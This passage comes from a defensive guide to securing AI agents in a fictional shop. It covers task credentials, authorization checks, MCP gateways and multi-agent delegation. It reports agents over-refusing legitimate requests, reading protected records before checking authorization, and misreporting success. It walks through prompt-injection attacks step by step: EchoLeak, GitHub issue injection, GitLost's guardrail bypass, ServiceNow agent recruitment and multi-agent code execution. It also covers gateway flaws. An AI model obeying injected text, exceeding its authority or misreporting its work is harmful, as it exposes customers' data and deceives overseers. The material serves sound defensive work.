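The agent can also damage the code it is supposed to repair. While fixing the refund bug, a hijacked agent could remove the check that an order belongs to the customer who wrote in. The sandbox allows this edit because the check is in the same file as the fix. The developer has to catch the edit in review, before the new code handles real refunds.

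## Giving an internal agent access on behalf of employees

After the developer fixes the bug, the shop moves the refund agent from her laptop to a company server, where the support staff can use it. A sandbox on the server can block connections the agent doesn't need, but it must allow the one to the order database, which returns data based on the credential sent with each request. The main choice in an internal tool is therefore whose authority the agent uses.

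### Three kinds of credential

Sam, a junior clerk, may read the records of the 200 customers he looks after, out of the shop's 50,000, and may refund up to $50. Sam asks the agent to deal with Dana's broken lamp, and this time the white text in her email tells the agent to collect as many customers' addresses as it can.

With a *shared service account*, the agent uses one login for every employee. That login must give access to whatever any of them might need, so the injected instruction can reach all 50,000 records, although Sam himself can open only 200. Sam can also misuse the agent without any injection, by asking it for a record he has no right to see.

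If the agent uses *Sam's own credentials*, the database applies his usual limits, and the instruction reaches only 200 records. But if a manager who may read every record handles the email, the instruction reaches all 50,000 again, and an attacker can keep sending emails until a manager handles one.

With a *task credential*, ordinary code first matches the email's sender to a customer. A separate service then issues a credential that covers only that customer's record and orders and expires after, say, 15 minutes. The instruction can reach only Dana's own record. If Sam handles 40 emails from different customers in a day and all of them contain injections, each email can expose only its sender's record, so at most 40 records are exposed.

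| Credential | Records in reach | What else is in reach | When access ends | Whom the database log names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 50,000 | Any refund the agent may issue | When someone replaces the key | The agent |
| Sam's own login | 200 | His mail, staff chat and payslips | When his login expires | Sam, even if the agent acted |
| Task credential | 1 | Refunds on Dana's two orders | After 15 minutes | Sam and the agent |

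OpenAI recommends short-lived task credentials and advises against shared or long-lived ones. One reason to keep token lifetimes short is that stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel a token that another service has already received. In OpenAI's guide, the agent also has an identity separate from any employee's, and each task is tied to both the agent and the person who started it.

A task credential must still give broad access when the task is broad. If Sam asks which of his customers bought a recalled lamp, the agent needs the records of all 200. An attacker who controls the model's output can request any access the model can, so the service that issues credentials should never grant more access than Sam has. Some older systems accept only a single key that gives access to everything. The shop can put a small service in front of such a system to hold the key and check Sam's rights on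 each request.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Keeping the shared account, telling the model who is asking, and relying on it to refuse requests the employee isn't authorized to make would be less work. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well models do this. It has 100 tasks, each with two versions of a simulated company. The employee's request is almost always identical in both versions but authorized in only one, and the agent has to look up the fact that determines whether it is authorized. The agent passes if it completes the work in the authorized version and does no harm in the other. The tests contain no injected instructions.

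The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. Two configurations of Gemini 4 took no consequential harmful actions but opened protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorized cases. Two configurations of GPT-6.2 rarely opened records too early but refused 31.8% to 45.2% of legitimate requests.

Premature reading made up 78.3% of all violations in the unauthorized versions. In one of Zhao and Lin's examples, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent fetches the payment policy and the recipient's confidential bank details at the same time, so it has already read the bank details when it finds that the recipient has failed verification and correctly refuses to pay.

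Everyday failure rates are probably lower, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to select and harden the tasks. They wrote a second set of tasks and froze it before running any model on it. On the 12 of these tasks that restrict reading, agents succeeded between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time, depending on the model. When they were told which checks to make, the rate rose to at least 97.2% for every model. The shop should therefore put the checks in the agent's instructions, but these results show only how agents tend to behave when no one is attacking them.

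*SudoBench* (2026) found a smaller benefit from telling models what the requester was authorized to do. With this information, models refused 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%, but they completed only 61% to 63% of authorized requests either way. For a rule as simple as "Sam may read these 200 records", a few lines of code in front of the database would refuse every forbidden request without blocking Sam's ordinary work.

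### Checks at the affected system

The order database and the payment service are the best places for this code because all access to the records or the money goes through them. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

The check also has to run on every call. If Sam moves to another team at noon, a session he opened at nine shouldn't keep giving him access to his old customers' data. A single session may also mix harmless and serious requests, which a check made only at login can't distinguish.

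Connecting an agent to a service doesn't authorize the agent to do everything the service allows. A helpdesk connector may let the agent search tickets, change them, write to customers and administer accounts. OpenAI treats these as separate permissions with different risks. The refund agent needs to search tickets and reply to one customer. The shop should remove the other permissions from the agent's credential as well as hiding the corresponding tools from the model, since an agent with a shell might use the credential directly.

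For databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) divides the check into three parts, all outside the model:

- *entity*: may this employee see this customer?
- *data*: may he use this source, such as the payment history?
- *field*: which details should the system hide, such as a fraud flag?

These checks should come before the query runs, and sometimes before the agent asks a clarifying question. Suppose Sam asks about "the Smith order" and the agent offers him a list of five Smiths. If he looks after only one of them, he learns from the list about four customers he shouldn't know of.

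### Search indexes and stale permissions

Many internal agents search an index that contains copies of the company's documents, cut into short passages. Copying a document into the index doesn't automatically copy its access rules.

Microsoft's Azure AI Search has a preview feature that copies these rules from SharePoint, a document store that many companies use. According to Microsoft, the program that builds the index must run with an application's own permissions, so the index can contain documents that few employees may open. The developer has to attach each document's access list to every passage taken from it.

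The lists can also go out of date. If a file has its own access list, the next successful indexing run picks up any change to its permissions. But when files inherit a change from their folder, the index keeps the old permissions until an administrator requests an update. Suppose Sam used to help with fraud reviews, and his manager removes him from the fraud folder on Friday. On Monday SharePoint refuses to open the folder for him, but the agent can still quote from it. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) warn of the same delay in one of their own designs. Where current permissions matter, the agent can query SharePoint directly, which Microsoft recommends for anyone who needs SharePoint's full permission rules.

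Even correct access lists don't help much if the system checks them too late. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a measurement by Namboothiri of systems that fetch the best-matching passages before checking permissions. These systems exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. The search should exclude unauthorized passages before it ranks the rest.

If the agent answers in a group chat, checking Sam's permissions alone isn't enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that everyone who will receive an answer must have the right to see the content used to produce it.

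### Agent memory

An agent's memory creates the same problem with text that never had an access list. A manager might tell the refund agent in a private chat that she suspects Dana of fraud. If the agent stores this and Sam later asks about Dana, a search of its memory will probably return the note.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each memory with its audience, the people present when the agent recorded it. If A is that audience and V is the set of people in the current conversation, the memory may enter the model's context only when

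V ⊆ A.

Only the manager is in the audience for the note about Dana, so the agent doesn't use it in Sam's conversation. When the agent combines several memories into one summary, only people in the audience for every one of those memories may see the summary. Someone with the right permission can share a particular memory more widely. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories.

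Liu tested this on 10,000 simulated conversation histories, and no forbidden memory entered any of the 200,000 contexts. A search that considered only relevance put forbidden memories into 82% of its contexts. The labels also helped the agent find memories that people were entitled to see, because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results. The guarantee depends on identifying people correctly and running the check on every memory read. It covers only who may see a memory, so a memory that passes the check may still be false.

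A false memory of an approval can be particularly harmful. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tests a filter that keeps a stored approval only if it came from someone entitled to give it. Some false approvals still got through because the agent had misrecorded what the person approved or whether the approval still applied. In 60 trials with such memories, agents took 58 unauthorized actions, compared with none when their memories were accurate. The payment service should therefore look up approvals in its own records and ignore what the agent remembers.

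### EchoLeak

As in the Agentforce attack, outsiders' text can reach an internal agent, whether through email, tickets or shared documents.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs made it leak data:

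1. They sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed to address the human reader. It never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The email repeated the instructions under headings such as "HR FAQs", so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.
3. When the employee asked one of those questions, Copilot followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary external links but missed a less common way of writing them.
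4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The page allowed images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address it received, so it passed the data to the researchers' server.

The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot searched with the employee's own permissions, the second kind of credential, which limited the theft to what the employee could read. But no boundary separated an outsider's email from internal data in the same context, and each safeguard against sending data out had a gap.

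Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that customers didn't have to do anything and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack. It also reports that Microsoft now strips images and the unusual kind of link from incoming external content.

Customers still have to decide whether Copilot should read outsiders' email. Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have excluded it before the fix. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* blames Copilot's default configuration and notes that organisations can exclude external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such an option, which might explain the difference. Excluding external mail would make an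 assistant less useful to support staff, whose work is largely answering it.

After the fix, The Next Web reported another Copilot vulnerability, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), in June 2026. One click on a crafted microsoft.com link could have exposed an employee's emails, calendar and files.

### From a public issue to private code

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrates a similar attack through GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. In the demonstration, a user connects Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server and asks the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contains an attacker's instructions. Following them, the agent reads the user's private repositories and publishes what it finds in a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone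 can read. The published text includes the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

The agent was using the user's access, and nothing separated repositories within a session. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant doesn't consider the attack a bug in GitHub's server and says GitHub couldn't fix it alone. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules, but a deployer can get much the same protection from a token that covers only one repository.

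GitHub later made such attacks harder. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would block tool calls that expose passwords or keys in public repositories. This check would not have caught the salary. In December, GitHub turned on filtering of suspicious content by default and added an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent public issues and comments only if their authors have permission to change the repository's code. The deployer still has to switch on lockdown mode and choose which repositories the token covers.

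A flaw in lockdown mode shows why each call needs its own check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* describes how a server with several users could keep running lockdown's checks with the first user's credentials, which could produce wrong results for everyone else. Version 1.1.2 fixed this.

In 2026, researchers at Noma Security found a similar leak, which they called GitLost, in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. These workflows run an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that read newly assigned issues, could read the organisation's other repositories, and replied in public comments. The researchers filed an issue asking for the contents of a file in a private repository, and the agent posted them. GitHub had guardrails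 against this, but the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally" to the request.

These workflows can't read other repositories by default, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To give them access, someone has to supply a personal access token, which carries an employee's authority. The workflow then uses that token for every issue, including those from strangers, so the token is in effect a shared account. GitHub documents that the agent can read every repository the token covers unless the deployer sets a limit.

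The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. Stopping the model from obeying such an issue may well be impossible, but a deployer can prevent this leak by denying the workflow's token access to private repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes another control, which limits the agent to chosen repositories and to content from trusted authors. This control can only narrow the access that the token grants.

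### Approval by a second person

Some actions are serious enough that neither Sam nor the agent should be able to complete them alone. These might include refunds above $50, changes to a supplier's bank account, and exports of the customer list. The payment service could hold a $90 refund until a manager approves it through a login that the agent can't use.

As with commands on a laptop, the manager should see the payment service's record of the refund instead of the agent's description, and her approval should cover only that refund. A manager who gets three requests a day may consider them more carefully than the developers in the earlier study, who approved most of the dangerous commands. She could still approve a bad one, so the daily limit on refunds should stay.

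Approval works less well when the harmful step is a read. In both GitHub cases, someone could have inspected the public post before it went out. EchoLeak had no such step, because the data left when Copilot displayed an ordinary answer. If Sam asks about a customer whose records he has no right to see, the harm occurs as soon as the answer appears on his screen.

The shop can require approval before a few unusual reads, such as opening a fraud file or exporting more than 20 records, but routine reads are too frequent for this. The reference solutions to Zhao and Lin's authorized tasks average 5.2 reads each, and at that rate Sam's 40 emails would generate 208 approval requests a day. For routine reads, the shop has to rely on narrow credentials and a cap on how many records each session can open.

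## Running an MCP gateway

Marketing now wants an agent that writes to past customers, and the warehouse wants one that tracks parcels. Both agents need some of the same mail and order tools as the support agent. If every tool server keeps its own list of agents, employees and limits, someone has to update all of them whenever a clerk changes teams. The shop therefore puts its tool servers behind an MCP gateway, which keeps the rules and credentials in one place, and every agent calls the gateway instead of the servers.

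### One refund through the gateway

Sam asks the support agent to refund $40 for Dana's lamp. The model writes a call to `issue_refund`, and the harness sends it to the gateway, which handles it in seven steps:

1. It verifies the token that came with the call. The token identifies Sam and the support agent, and the gateway rejects it if it has expired or names another service as its audience.
2. It looks up which tools this agent may use for Sam. The refund tool is on the list, but marketing's mailing tool isn't.
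3. It checks the arguments. The order must be one of Dana's, and the amount can't exceed Sam's $50 limit.
4. It exchanges the token for a different one that the payment server accepts.
5. It forwards the call with the new token.
6. It inspects the result, for example by removing web links.
7. It logs who made the call, the tool, the arguments and the result.

The gateway needs the list in step 2 both when the agent requests its tools and when it calls one. Hiding a tool isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the model's output can name a tool the agent was never shown. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, tool lists specify how long a client may keep them and whether users may share a copy. pgEdge, a database company, marks its server's lists as public because they are the same for every caller. A gateway that filters lists by employee must not do this, or Sam's agent might receive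 his manager's list from a cache.

Step 3 takes the most work to set up because nothing in the call shows that order 5120 is Dana's. The gateway has to get that from the order database or the task credential.

The first five steps can provide guarantees, because ordinary code carries them out. Even an attacker who writes every call can't use a tool outside Sam's list or refund more than $50 at a time. Inspecting results is less dependable, because although code can remove every link, spotting a hidden instruction in an email takes a classifier, which will miss some. The log covers every call that passes through the gateway, as long as the gateway refuses calls it can't record.

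A gateway can also apply rules that no single tool server could. It might block exports of customer records for the rest of a task once the agent has read a stranger's email. To do this, it has to match each call to its task, which it can do using the task credential. MCP also defines standard names for trace identifiers, which let staff follow one refund through several systems' logs. But the client supplies those identifiers, so they are more useful for investigations than for access decisions.

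### What the gateway can't see

A developer can start an MCP server on her own laptop and connect to it through standard input and output. None of that traffic reaches the gateway, so only the laptop's sandbox can limit it.

Agents may also be able to reach a tool server without going through the gateway. If the support agent has a shell and finds an old payment key in a settings file, it can call the payment service itself and skip all seven steps. The shop should cancel old keys, make each tool server refuse callers other than the gateway, and test this by sending requests from the agent's machine. A flaw in the gateway can also let requests skip its checks. An advisory in GitLab's database describes such a flaw in Kuadrant's MCP gateway, where a request with a particular header could reach any connected server without passing the session check or the permission filter. In some installations,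 the required header value wasn't secret.

Some calls comply with every rule and still do harm. A reply to Dana could use a permitted tool and go to a permitted address, yet promise her a free sofa or include another customer's address. The gateway can search for obvious patterns such as card numbers, but an attacker can get around that by having the model spell out the digits. Keeping other customers' data out of the agent's context is safer.

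Once the payment server accepts a call, the gateway can log only what the server reports. A faulty server could issue the refund twice and report it once. Slow jobs make this worse because, under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can answer a call with an identifier for work it will finish later. If Sam loses his refund rights at noon, a job that the server accepted at 11:59 may continue until someone cancels it. The shop should therefore compare the gateway's log with the payment service's own records.

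### Why each service needs its own token

The exchange in step 4 is needed because MCP forbids the gateway from forwarding Sam's token to the payment server, a practice it calls *token passthrough*. Forwarding would be simpler, since the token already shows who Sam is.

A forwarded token would work only if the payment server accepted tokens issued for the gateway. Every agent has one of those, so an agent with a shell could send its token straight to the payment server and avoid the $50 check. The gateway would also give Sam's token to every other tool server his agent uses. If one of them were a hostile translation service, its operator would then have a token that works for payments. Model Context Protocol's security guide adds that passthrough makes incidents harder to investigate, because the payment server's log may show an identity other than that of the program that forwarded the call.

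With separate tokens, Sam's agent holds one that works only at the gateway. The gateway acts as a client of the payment service and gets a second token from that service's authorization server. The translation service never receives either token, so a token stolen from it can't be used for payments.

This depends on the authorization server. Under Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a client must name the intended service when it requests a token, but this ties the token to that service only if the authorization server supports the feature. The wrong-token test described earlier will show whether it does.

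The new token also has to identify Sam and not just the gateway, or the shop has gone back to a shared service account.

### Consent for each client

Some outside services know the gateway as a single client. The shop's bookkeeping service, for instance, might have one registration called "Shop gateway", which every program behind the gateway uses. Suppose the gateway also lets new programs register themselves, and the bookkeeping service remembers a user's approval with a browser cookie. Together, these conveniences can turn the gateway into a confused deputy:

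1. The manager connects her own agent to the books. The bookkeeping service asks whether Shop gateway may have access, she agrees, and her browser stores the cookie.
2. An attacker registers his program with the gateway and gives an address he controls as the place to send login codes.
3. He gets the manager to click a link that starts a login for his program.
4. The bookkeeping service finds the cookie for Shop gateway, skips the question and sends a code back to the gateway.
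5. The gateway completes the login by sending a code of its own to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now use the books as the manager.

The attacker doesn't need a password or a hijacked model, because the manager approved the gateway and the bookkeeping service can't identify which program behind the gateway is using that approval.

MCP requires the gateway to ask for the user's approval itself before sending the user to the outside service, and to keep a record of which programs each user has approved. The attacker's program isn't in the manager's record, so the gateway shows her a page with the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The gateway must prevent other websites from embedding this page, since they could trick her into clicking "approve" without seeing it. It must also wait until she approves before storing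 the value that marks her login as valid, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the page.

The attack now needs the manager's approval, which she may give without reading the page. The attacker probably chose the program's name, so the address is the better clue. A company can avoid relying on her judgment by registering its few client programs by hand and refusing all others.

The July revision discourages automatic registration but doesn't remove it. The preferred replacement is for a program to identify itself with the web address of a document describing it. The shop could then accept only documents on its own domain.

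### What the July 2026 revision changed

In the previous revision of MCP, a client began with a handshake and could then receive a session identifier to send with every later call. An operator running several copies of a server had to route all of a client's calls to the same copy or have the copies share a session store. The July revision removed the handshake and the sessions. Each call now carries the protocol version and the client program's name, so any copy can answer it. The client supplies that name itself, so the gateway still has to verify a token on every call.

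The identifiers that servers now use instead of sessions are called *state handles*. Suppose the payment server lets agents prepare a refund and submit it later. Sam's draft is number 81, and his manager's draft for $90 is number 82. If Dana's email hijacks Sam's agent, the model can write 82 instead of 81. A server that checks only whether the draft exists will let the agent change or submit the manager's refund.

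If the server follows the Model Context Protocol's recommendation and stores each handle with the user's identity from the verified token, it looks for a draft 82 belonging to Sam and finds nothing. Random handles are harder to guess, but they don't replace this check. The protocol's release candidate announcement lists the model's ability to see handles and pass them between tools as an advantage, but this also gives handles more chances to leak.

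The check does nothing if the gateway uses one account for everybody, because all the drafts then belong to the same user. Even with Sam's identity in the token, Dana's email could reach a draft that Sam prepared for another customer. Tying the handle to the task as well would prevent that.

The July revision also requires clients to copy the method and tool name from the body of a call into two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. Model Context Protocol Blog says this lets gateways "route and authorize on headers directly", without reading the body. But the tool server acts on the body. If the header names `find_orders` and the body names `issue_refund`, a gateway that reads only the header will approve a search and the tool server will issue a refund.

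MCP therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers don't match it, but older servers don't have this check. Even pgEdge's current server compares the two only when a request uses the new revision, since requests using older revisions aren't supposed to have the headers. A gateway that authorizes requests by their headers should refuse requests that use older revisions or read the body itself.

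A hijacked model can't normally create a mismatch between the header and the body, because the harness builds both from the same tool call. An attacker would need to control the client program, or have a shell and a copy of the agent's token. The attack is therefore less likely, but reading the body costs far less than a forged refund.

A tool server can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests using this to route or rate-limit calls by region or tenant. For refunds, the header could carry the amount, but only in whole cents, since MCP doesn't allow decimal numbers there. Because the tool server chooses which arguments to copy, a hostile server can leave out the ones the gateway needs.

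The remaining changes concern logins. A gateway may deal with dozens of authorization servers, which exposes it to the mix-up attack described earlier, where a hostile server obtains an authorization code issued by an honest one. Clients must now check the issuer's name if the response includes it. A future revision is expected to require clients to reject responses without the name, and a gateway operator who controls the authorization servers can do so already.

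The revision also ties a client's registration to the authorization server that issued it. If the translation service announces that it has moved its logins to a new authorization server, the gateway must register there and may not present its existing client ID and secret. Without this rule, an attacker who ran the new server might collect credentials that work at the old one.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

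A tool server can attack an agent that never calls it. The server's operator writes its tools' descriptions, and the model reads every tool's description when it decides what to do. Putting malicious instructions in a description is called *tool poisoning*.

In the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, which Invariant Labs published in 2025, the hostile server switched to a poisoned description only after the user had approved a harmless one. The hostile server had no access to WhatsApp, but its instructions led the model to send the messages through the trusted server, which did what the agent requested.

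A gateway can prevent the switch by *pinning* definitions. When the shop approves a tool, the gateway stores its name, description and all its arguments, including their descriptions, since the model reads those too. It then gives agents the stored copy. It also compares each new tool list from the server with that copy. If a tool's definition has changed, the gateway disables the tool until someone reviews it. This works even if the server never announces the change.

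Definitions may contain links to text at other web addresses, and that text could change while the pinned definition stayed the same. MCP forbids programs from following such links automatically. A gateway could also refuse any definition that contains one.

Pinning guarantees that the model sees only definitions the shop has reviewed. The reviewer may still miss a poisoned description in the first review. The server's operator can also change what the tool does without changing its description, or put hostile instructions in the tool's results. And if a server has a new version every week, reviewers may start to approve changes out of habit.

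The shop can limit these attacks by keeping untrusted servers away from valuable tools. In the WhatsApp case, the theft depended on one agent having access to both servers. The gateway can block any agent with access to payments or customers' mail from using the outside servers that marketing has added.

### Attacks on gateways

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to reach more than a hundred model providers, and it can connect agents to MCP servers. The security company Wiz found it in about a third of the cloud environments in its data. In 2026 Wiz disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let attackers without a valid key use tools behind LiteLLM.

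LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted both its own keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub, which it passed on. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, explains that when a token failed the key check, LiteLLM treated it as a token for an outside service and continued with an empty identity. An intruder could therefore open a session with any made-up token and call every tool that the company had made available to all LiteLLM users. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases, but operators who follow this advice presumably expect "all users" to mean people who have logged in.

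This flaw grew out of token passthrough. LiteLLM accepted tokens it had no way to check, whereas a gateway that accepts only its own tokens can refuse all others. Sending the endpoint a wrong token, the test suggested earlier for any MCP server, would have revealed the problem.

LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0 in April. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), Wiz first saw attackers exploit the flaw against decoy servers on 7 July, ten weeks after the fix and a day before the public record of the flaw appeared. On 2 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

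Many operators had left their gateways open independently of this flaw. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 of them, or 9.6%, accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no authentication, and the other 103 had kept the example key. The scan did not cover gateways inside company networks, which may be better or worse run. Expert Insights reports that in September LiteLLM still came with the example key in two common types of installation.

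An administrator key is more dangerous than the MCP flaw, which didn't give intruders administrator rights. LiteLLM lets administrators add local MCP servers, which it starts as programs on its own machine, so anyone who becomes an administrator can run code on the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade-off that the patches leave in place. A separate bug, CVE-2026-42271, let ordinary users with a valid key start programs too. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers used it to install a cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's decoys, and that some searched LiteLLM's memory for its master key.

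An attacker who controls a gateway can also attack the agents that rely on it. LiteLLM carries the model's replies back to the harness, so the attacker can insert tool calls that the model didn't write. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* combines three flaws to turn an ordinary user into an administrator, then uses that access to demonstrate the attack on Claude Code. When a developer types "hello", the attacker gains control of her machine. The untrusted-model test assumes an attacker who writes the model's entire output, and controlling the gateway lets him do this without prompt injection.

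On 6 December 2026, OffSeq's Threat Radar, an online vulnerability tracker, listed another critical flaw in LiteLLM. The flaw lets someone read files without logging in.

Docker's MCP Gateway had a different kind of flaw, CVE-2026-55887. The gateway runs MCP servers in containers started from packages called images. An image can have a label that describes its server. According to Eventus Security's *Docker MCP Gateway Vulnerability Bypasses Container Isolation*, versions from 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2 also took settings for the container from this label. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), which summarises Docker's advisory, reports that a malicious image could give itself access to the host's files and run code on the host with full rights. The victim first had to choose the image or use a catalogue that included it.

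The flaw resembles prompt injection, since the gateway treated a description as instructions, but this flaw was in a parser, which a programmer can fix. CERT-RENATER, the security team of France's academic network, relays Docker's statement that the gateway now reads only descriptive fields from the label. In older versions, the container offered no protection against the kind of hostile server it was meant to contain.

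Remote servers can attack a gateway through its login process. When the gateway connects to a new server, it fetches login details from web addresses that the server supplies. A hostile server can supply an internal address instead, such as the one where many cloud machines obtain their credentials. The Model Context Protocol's guide requires clients that run on servers to consider this risk, but only recommends (SHOULD) that they block internal addresses. An operator can block them by sending the gateway's outgoing requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations.

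### One gateway or several

With a gateway, the shop can remove Sam's access, disable a bad tool and read the log in one place. But the gateway also holds the credentials for everything behind it, so an attacker who broke into it could steal them all.

Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one server. If ten tool servers each hold the credentials for one service, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but it usually exposes only one service. If a gateway holds all ten sets of credentials, the chance of a break-in there is 2%, but it exposes all ten services. The expected loss is 0.2 services a year in both cases. However, an attacker with access to the shop's mail, orders and payments together can do more damage than three attackers with access to one each.

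On these figures, a gateway is worth having only if the shop runs it more carefully than it would run ten separate servers. That is plausible, because one team can install an update faster than ten teams. But a gateway doesn't fix the flaws in the tool servers behind it, and the number of gateways with no key or the example key suggests that many operators aren't especially careful.

The shop can keep most of the gateway's benefit while concentrating less access in it. The gateway should obtain short-lived tokens for each task instead of storing permanent keys, so that an intruder gets only the access in use during the break-in. This helps only if the intruder can't obtain new tokens for arbitrary employees, so the authorization server should require a valid token from the employee's own login before issuing another.

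Payments could have their own gateway that marketing's agents can't reach. Model traffic and tool calls should go through separate software, so that one break-in doesn't give an attacker both the model's replies and the tools. Neither gateway's administration page should be reachable from the internet or from the machines where agents run, and local MCP servers should run on a different machine.

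For a single developer with two tool servers, a gateway is probably more trouble than it saves, and sandboxing each server would improve security more. For a company with several departments, I expect the central log and quick removal of access to justify a gateway, provided that the payment service enforces its own limits. An attacker who controls the gateway can bypass a $1,000 daily cap that is set only there.

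## Passing work and authority between agents

As the workload grows, the shop splits its refund agent into four. A reader summarises each email, an order agent looks up purchases, a payment agent issues refunds, and a coordinator plans and assigns the work. This improves security in one way, because the agent that reads strangers' text no longer needs access to payments. But the coordinator acts on the reader's summaries, and the payment agent acts on the coordinator's requests. If a summary includes Dana's white text, the gateway may receive a refund request from the right agent with a valid token, and nothing in the call shows that Dana's email prompted it.

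When one agent passes work to another, the first model's output becomes the second's instructions. Authority has to pass along with the work, since a payment agent can't issue a refund without permission. Mistakes and costs can also multiply, because an agent that can start other agents may start many of them.

### Hijacking the coordinator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested what happens when a group of agents reads a hostile file or web page. They used four models from OpenAI and Google and three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with few changes to the defaults. In the main experiment, a user made a harmless request that took the agents to a web page disguised as an error report. They counted the attack as successful if the agents ran code that would give the attacker control of the machine.

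It succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and the type of coordinator. (The rates listed for individual models average higher, at 49% to 77%.) Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time.

The difference comes from how the agents coordinate. Besides content, they exchange status reports, such as "done" or "failed, needs permission", which the coordinator uses to choose the next agent. The agent that opened the page relayed the fake error accurately, and the coordinator tried to solve the problem by calling the agent that could run code. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents as confused deputies, because they turn an attacker's request into what looks like a report from a trusted agent.

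GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked for it directly, but groups of agents using GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the code.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The rates also varied with the setup. MetaGPT's rate fell from 45% to 3% when the attack came from a local file instead of a web page. But the design is weak regardless of the model, because a stranger's text could influence which agent ran next. The shop can prevent most of that influence by having the reader return only a choice from a list of Dana's orders, and by having the harness, not the model, report errors as fixed codes.

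### Agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can look for other agents when they can't finish a task alone. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that researchers at the security company AppOmni had used this feature to steal data.

The researchers set up an account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing instructions. An administrator then asked a harmless agent to process the ticket. The agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent that could edit records, and the second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's own. The agents could do this because Now Assist normally gives them the rights of whoever starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on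 throughout. In other tests, agents made an attacker's account an administrator or emailed data out of the company.

The recruiting was possible because, by default, the standard models support it, agents published to the same channel join the same team, and every published agent is visible to its teammates. AppOmni demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni's Aaron Costello agreed that this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". He recommends that a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email, and that companies split their agents into small teams, each containing only the agents needed for one task. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour. Of these measures, only splitting agents into teams works even if nobody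 notices the attack. The shop can do this by setting the harness to let the coordinator call only three named agents and the reader call none.

### How far an injection can spread

An injection can also include instructions for an agent to pass it on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this under conditions that should make spreading difficult. Each simulated user had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants couldn't message one another. The users exchanged only ordinary documents, one of which contained an attack. To spread, the attack had to enter an assistant's memory, reappear in a later document on another subject, and enter the memory of the next assistant that read that document.

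The researchers ran the attack in 36 workflows they hadn't used to develop it, each with 3 to 12 assistants. They also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents.

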